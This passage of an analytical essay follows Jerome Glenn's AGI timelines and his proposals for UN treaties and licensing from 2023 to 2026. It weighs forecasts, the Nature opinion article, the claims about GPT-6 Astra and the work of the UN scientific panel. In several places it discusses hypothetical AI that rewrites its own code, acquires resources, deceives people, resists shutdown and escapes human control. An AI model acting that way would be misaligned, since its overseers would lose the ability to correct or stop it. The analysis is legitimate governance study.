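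Glenn also wrote that half of AI researchers surveyed by the "Center for Human Technology" see at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI. The figure comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, and the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, popularised it. Of the survey's 738 participants, 162 answered a question about how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 10%, so "half of AI researchers" means about 81 people, some of whom may have had disempowerment in mind rather than extinction. The question set no date, so the result can support Glenn's claim that the stakes are high but not his claim that time is short.

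### Five years for AGI and ten for a treaty

Glenn had allowed ten years or more for a treaty. If governments had begun negotiating in June 2025, the treaty would have taken effect in 2035 at the earliest, five years after the end of the period he gave for AGI's arrival. In 2023, his dates for the treaty and for AGI had roughly coincided. By 2025, the evidence he used to show that the treaty was urgent also implied that it would come too late.

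In the *Horizons* essay, Glenn wrote that political leaders would have to act with an "expediency never before witnessed" to put licensing systems and a UN agency in place before AGI is released on the internet. In his June slides, he listed a new EU law for AGI, an Assembly session leading to an international agency, and national licensing systems, and concluded, "We should get all this done in three years."

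Three years from June 2025 is June 2028, two years before 2030 but only seven months before Altman's latest date. This is a target, and Glenn offered no evidence that a treaty could be ready that quickly. In November, his *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (2025) repeated the three-year target, which moved the deadline to November 2028. By the time it appeared, he was asking his audience to write to their presidents and foreign ministers to get the first step, the Assembly session, under way.

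The UN itself moved slowly in 2025. Governments had agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The General Assembly adopted the panel's terms of reference the following August, along with a global dialogue on AI governance, according to a UN press release. The panel is advisory and has no regulatory power, yet it took 11 months to reach that stage.

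The framework convention proposed by the panel could save time, because governments would first agree on shared aims and add detailed protocols later. A framework could perhaps be ready in three years, but it might still lack the rules that matter to Glenn, such as licences and limits on dangerous development. Climate diplomacy had a similar delay. The UN's framework convention on climate change took effect in 1994, but its first binding emission limits did not take effect until 2005. Glenn used climate change as an example of how slowly governments respond to a danger they have known about for decades.

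National licensing is quicker and needs no treaty. A few governments could cover most of the leading developers, but Glenn wants everyone covered. Licensing is therefore the most practical part of his three-year plan, though its practicality does not show that international rules can come first.

His comparison with the Cold War is more hopeful. Many people then thought a nuclear world war was inevitable, he wrote, but shared fear of an uncontrolled arms race led to agreements to manage it. The example shows that bitter rivals can cooperate when they are frightened enough, but those agreements came years after the first bombs. Glenn needs governments to agree on AGI before anyone has built it, when there is less to frighten them. He also insisted that AGI is harder to manage than uranium, which "cannot re-write its own atomic code". If he is right, governments cannot wait as long to agree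 on AGI as they did on nuclear weapons.

In his last reply, Glenn borrows Geoffrey Hinton's remark that regulation may be impossible but we have to try. In the November slides he added, "That is the only moral position". The remark is a good reason to begin negotiating even if the chance of success is small, provided that the attempt does not crowd out something better. But it also implies that the rules may well not come first, so anyone who accepts it should also plan for a treaty that arrives after AGI. The panel wrote that AGI's impact "may be irreversible", which leaves some room for such a treaty. Glenn left less room, warning that AGI and ASI could spread through the internet and make later regulation irrelevant.

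### Why wait, and why use a date at all?

Some critics thought new UN bodies were premature because, by Glenn's account, governments should first establish which gaps existing UN agencies cannot fill. He called this short-sighted and replied, as he had in 2023, that new institutions would take years to create and would not stop innovation in the meantime. This reply does not identify a gap that existing agencies cannot fill. His stronger answer is that no existing agency licenses AGI or can inspect it, and that the panel asked only for a feasibility study of a new agency, which is a reasonable way to find out whether one is needed. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's advisory body on AI had also left "An international AI agency?" as a question.

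Wood accepted the case for UN action, but on dw2 he described himself as pessimistic that the Assembly would ever pay enough attention to AGI. His doubt carries some weight because he wants Glenn to succeed. He could also imagine scenarios in which humanity cooperates, and he urged readers to press their foreign ministries for time on the Assembly's agenda. *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (2025), his August review of Glenn's new book, opens with his misreading of a sentence in the book: "Humanity has never faced a greater problem than itself." He thought the mistake summed up the challenge rather well.

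Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, disagree that policy should revolve around AGI's arrival. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that a new capability changes society only after people build products with it and organisations adopt them, which may take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They would rather make institutions resilient to many kinds of misuse and accident than rely on stopping the spread of powerful AI, an approach they fear would concentrate power in a few hands. Kapoor was therefore unsurprised by METR's November results on open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports.

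On this view, a treaty that depends on predicting one moment is badly designed, whether the date is 2030 or 2050. Slow adoption is a strong argument about jobs and economic growth, but it is less convincing against Glenn's main fear, an AGI that improves itself and escapes control, because such a system might not need a hospital or a bank to adopt it first. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that capability is not the same as power, and that people can still restrict what AI systems can reach. If they are right, governments could still do much after AGI arrives, and even a treaty that took effect in 2035 would be useful. But if an AGI could obtain money, computers and access for itself, Glenn would be right that those years matter, and his three-year target would look too slow to anyone who believed Altman's date.

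## 2026: three stages of AGI, and the claim that the first is here

In 2025 Glenn still placed AI agents in a grey area short of AGI, but in March 2026 he signed the Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*, which treated early AGI as a fact. The Club of Rome is an association best known for *The Limits to Growth*, its 1972 report on population and resources. About forty people signed the letter, few of them AI specialists. They again asked for a special session of the Assembly on AGI, and wrote that early forms of it "have already been announced by the journal Nature". They expected more advanced forms "most likely" within this decade, a stronger forecast than the "might well" of Glenn's UN panel.

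The letter is undated, but the Club of Rome's press release, *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), gives its publication date as 16 March. A week later, Glenn's own organisation, The Millennium Project, published a more careful summary, *Open Letter calling for an urgent UN Special Session on AGI* (2026), which omits the journal and says only that scientists are discussing early AGI.

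### What Nature published

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) was an opinion article in Nature's February issue, not an announcement by the journal. It gives the views of four academics at the University of California San Diego. Nature invited them to write it, according to Johnson, who wrote about the article for the university.

Chen and colleagues began with a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. They dropped any requirement that individual people also fail to meet, such as never making mistakes or mastering every field. They then sorted the evidence for general intelligence into three levels of difficulty. The first is ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 test people took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second is expert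 work, including winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several subjects. The third is making revolutionary discoveries. They argued that current models had reached the first two levels, and that hardly any human reaches the third.

Several readers of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy site Daily Nous, were unconvinced. Tim Maudlin objected that an enormous look-up table could give all the right answers without intelligence, so behaviour cannot show whether a machine is intelligent. He may be right, but little in Glenn's argument depends on this, because a machine that breaks into a power grid does the same damage whether or not it understands what it is doing.

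Will Conner, who claimed no expertise, suggested that general intelligence might require a system to form new goals and pursue them. Chen and colleagues replied that intelligence "does not require autonomy", and compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. But the AGI in Glenn's 2023 paper acts autonomously and rewrites its own code. The article therefore supports the letter only for a kind of AGI without these abilities, which are the ones Glenn fears.

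### Early, mid and later AGI

Two months later Glenn drew this distinction himself. In slides for the UNCPGA, Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, divided AGI into three stages:

| Stage | Glenn's description in May 2026 | Closest earlier definition | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AGI | Equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks | AGI in the UNCPGA panel's 2025 report | "Some say" it exists |
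| Mid AGI | Rewrites its own code, and keeps learning and improving itself | AGI in Glenn's 2023 paper | In 2 to 5 years, so 2028 to 2031 |
| Later AGI | Passes into ASI, beyond human control | The emergence of ASI in the 2023 paper | No date |

The matches are close but not exact. The panel had required human-level performance on "most" cognitive tasks, a stricter standard than "diverse" tasks. ASI, which used to be classed as a separate kind of AI, now begins as the last stage of AGI.

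The three stages are useful because they separate two meanings of AGI that Glenn and his panel had mixed in 2025, and because they emphasize self-improvement, as Glenn did in 2023. Developers can test, correct or withdraw a model that does not change itself, however capable it is, but Glenn warns that without regulation, mid AGI might be impossible to turn off. If that is the real danger, the deadline for regulation has not changed, and nothing Chen and colleagues wrote shows that governments have missed it.

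A critic would answer that Glenn moved the deadline for rules just as it arrived. The report he oversaw in May 2025 urged the UN to prepare for AGI, which it defined much as he now defines early AGI. If Chen and colleagues are right, that AGI existed within nine months, with no international rules in force. The dates have also slipped. In April 2024 the Millennium Project expected AGI between 2027 and 2029. Two years later, Glenn's range for mid AGI ends in 2031.

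I would not call this evasion, because the definition of mid AGI is older than the forecast that it rescues.

But the scheme needs a test for mid AGI, stated in advance, and the slides do not include one. It is already hard to tell whether AI has reached that stage. Yoshua Bengio told reporters in July that AI now writes the vast majority of the code for the next versions of AI, according to a transcript of the UN briefing. Whether that counts as AI rewriting itself depends on how much the engineers still decide.

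Glenn's slide on when to shut AI down is the closest thing to a test, because an inspector could look for each of its four conditions. He takes them from the head of Microsoft AI: the system improves itself by rewriting its code, sets its own goals, acquires resources and acts autonomously, all without human involvement. However, in his 2023 paper, Glenn reserves goal-setting for ASI. By his account, mid AGI may already be impossible to turn off, so a government that waited for all four conditions would act one stage too late.

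### Altman's two dates

Glenn again took his dates mostly from people who run AI companies. In an essay written in January, Glenn (2026) repeated Eric Schmidt's 2025 "San Francisco Consensus" of three to five years, which means 2028 to 2030. The May slides quote Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the size and urgency of the change, but neither quotation includes a date. Elon Musk's date of 2030 is for superintelligence. Glenn wrote that Sam Altman's estimate for AGI had "changed from 2030 to 2028" at a summit in India.

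Altman's statements do not support this. In September 2025 he told the newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no models able to do things that people cannot, as Fortune (2025) reported. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 he said early versions of true superintelligence were perhaps a couple of years away. He added that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, according to Outlook Business.

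Both statements concern AI that outdoes people, not AGI. They are consistent, since Altman would be surprised if such AI had not arrived by 2030 but thinks it could arrive by 2028. Glenn's summary also understates Altman's position in one respect, because Altman had already predicted that AGI itself would arrive before January 2029.

Glenn quoted the other half of the speech correctly. Altman expected that the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally and respond quickly as circumstances change (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*). This is more useful to Glenn than the date because such an agency would inspect Altman's own company, though "may need" commits Altman to very little.

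Bengio's July briefing contains better support for the early end of "2-5 years". He reported that some people in AI companies think AI could be designing its own improved successors in 18 months to two years, which means 2028. Bengio himself was agnostic and thought progress might also stall the next month, although he saw no evidence of a plateau.

### "AGI has arrived"

In September two company leaders went further than "some say". OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and on Sunday 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". In the same post he promised 400,000 more of the chips that such models run on, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

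OpenAI president Greg Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he gave the interview before the company announced Astra, so he was not responding to outside tests of the finished product.

Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman defined it for him as an AI able to start a technology business and build it into one worth $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). In September Huang gave no definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused him of trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". The research firm Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, agreed that Huang's post sounded like marketing, but complained that Marcus was now asking for abilities closer to superintelligence. Glenn's stages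 are open to the same complaint, although he does give the early stage a name.

The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, examined the evidence in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper considers Astra's results against the many tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, none of which the field as a whole accepts. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The test's makers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

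Astra's other results were uneven. It solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which test it as an agent. Nobody had tried it on some of the other proposed tests. OpenAI had meanwhile announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. An unreleased model, more capable than Astra, produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The AGI Society pointed out that what several systems achieve together is not evidence of what any one of them can do.

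All this makes early AGI more plausible than it was when Glenn signed the letter. The Navier–Stokes proof even comes close to the level of discovery that Chen and colleagues thought no one should demand. But the scores do not measure whether a system can improve itself without people, so Huang and Brockman could both be right about AGI while mid AGI is years away.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

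Benjamin Todd, a writer who argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, checked 18 months of AI predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events, had underestimated it the most. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September. His findings weaken the case for discounting Glenn's dates of 2028 to 2031 on the grounds that experts usually expect too much of AI.

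AI researchers made the most striking wrong forecast. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve a great open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, and Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds more open problems by October. Glenn's early AGI dates looked rash in 2023 because surveys like this one gave later dates. Those surveys now deserve less weight.

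In Todd's account, company leaders made the best predictions and were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. Applying the same rule to Bengio's 18 months to two years gives a range from the beginning of 2028 to the middle of 2032, close to Glenn's. The rule comes from much shorter predictions, so this is only a rough check.

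Although some forecasts were too low, the research group Epoch AI found that most median predictions for 2025 were close. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Todd notes that most people correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Benchmark progress without large economic effects fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption.

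### What the UN did

The UN appointed 40 experts from 37 countries to its new scientific panel on AI in February. They wrote a preliminary report in about six weeks and published it on 1 July, although the March letter's signatories had expected the first results to take a full year. UN News' *‘The science is here’* lists warnings including that nobody can guarantee AI agents will obey instructions, and that reliable ways of keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking.

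The panel makes no recommendations. A reporter asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, answered that this was not its role. He thought recommending policies would politicise the science. The UN can evidently move faster than Glenn feared when it only has to agree on facts, but the treaty he wants would require countries to agree on rules.

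Glenn's May slides describe more disagreement on the panel, in an account he attributes to Bengio. There was "unfortunately no AGI working group", although the letter had asked for one. Members worried much more about present harms, inequality and human rights, and some resisted topics they saw as hypothetical. They would mention deception by AI, but not that it could plausibly lead to a loss of control. The resistance came from ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry.

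Glenn was relaying one side of an argument, before the report was finished. The published warning about control suggests that Bengio's side won at least part of that argument. Ressa described the report's contents as "the minimum we all agree on", and a report written that way will leave out anything a determined minority rejects. The absence of AGI from the report is therefore only weak evidence that the members think the danger is remote.

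Governments were to take up the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The dialogue has a political mandate to seek agreement among states on policy, but it covers AI in general. The Assembly does not appear to have called a special session on AGI. Glenn and his allies asked for one in September 2024, and in May 2026 he still listed it among the things member states should request. In June 2025 he allowed three years for the whole programme, and half of that time has now passed.

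Some other items on the May list could move sooner. The Future of Life Institute is drafting a treaty that would give diplomats a text to start from. José Jaime Villalobos, a member of Glenn's 2025 panel, leads that work. Glenn also wanted the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the association of national parliaments, to prepare a model law for licensing AGI, which would not require a treaty.

### Glenn's statements since July

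On the second day of the Geneva meeting, Glenn recorded an interview with Professor Thomas Reuter, host of the programme Extra InfoHub. *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (Di Berardo, 2026) reports that Glenn saw signs of emerging ASI already, and argued that the time to act in advance was short and might be running out quickly. The summary gives no examples of these signs. This claim is hard to reconcile with his slides from two months earlier, which place ASI after a mid AGI that is itself two to five years away. Glenn also spoke of quiet moves towards an agreement between the United States and China, which would cover most of the leading developers without a universal treaty.

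On 15 August The Millennium Project (2026) released *Future AI–AGI*, a 169-page study with Glenn as lead author. It brings together the views of the 55 experts, the governance proposals and five new scenarios. According to the announcement, people may face several AIs more capable than themselves "within the next few years". But the expert views date from 2023, when Stuart Russell still thought AGI was at least a decade away. The announcement describes today's AI as narrow, although Glenn had signed a letter five months earlier that treated early AGI as real.

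It quotes Russell's warning that creating AGI before solving the problems of governing it would be a "fatal mistake". Russell's demand differs slightly from a call for a quick treaty, because rules can also come first if developers wait, and asking them to wait does not require predicting when AGI will arrive. It also quotes Glenn, who hedges as he did in his 2023 paper, saying that if the initial conditions are wrong, "there may be no second chance".

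The scenarios run to 2035 and range from failure to success. Glenn says on the study's web page that he wrote them with Ben Goertzel, Mariana Todorova, David Wood and the futurist José Cordeiro. Goertzel and Wood had both doubted that governments would act in time. If mid AGI arrives by 2031, the scenarios must also cover at least four years of living with it.

Glenn's most recent engagement was a forum in Bangkok on 4 December 2026. The advance notice, *AI/AGI Diplomacy and Great Power Rivalry* (Di Berardo, 2026), lists him alongside Zhou Zhanggui, a security researcher at China's Zhejiang University, and speakers from Thailand, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka.
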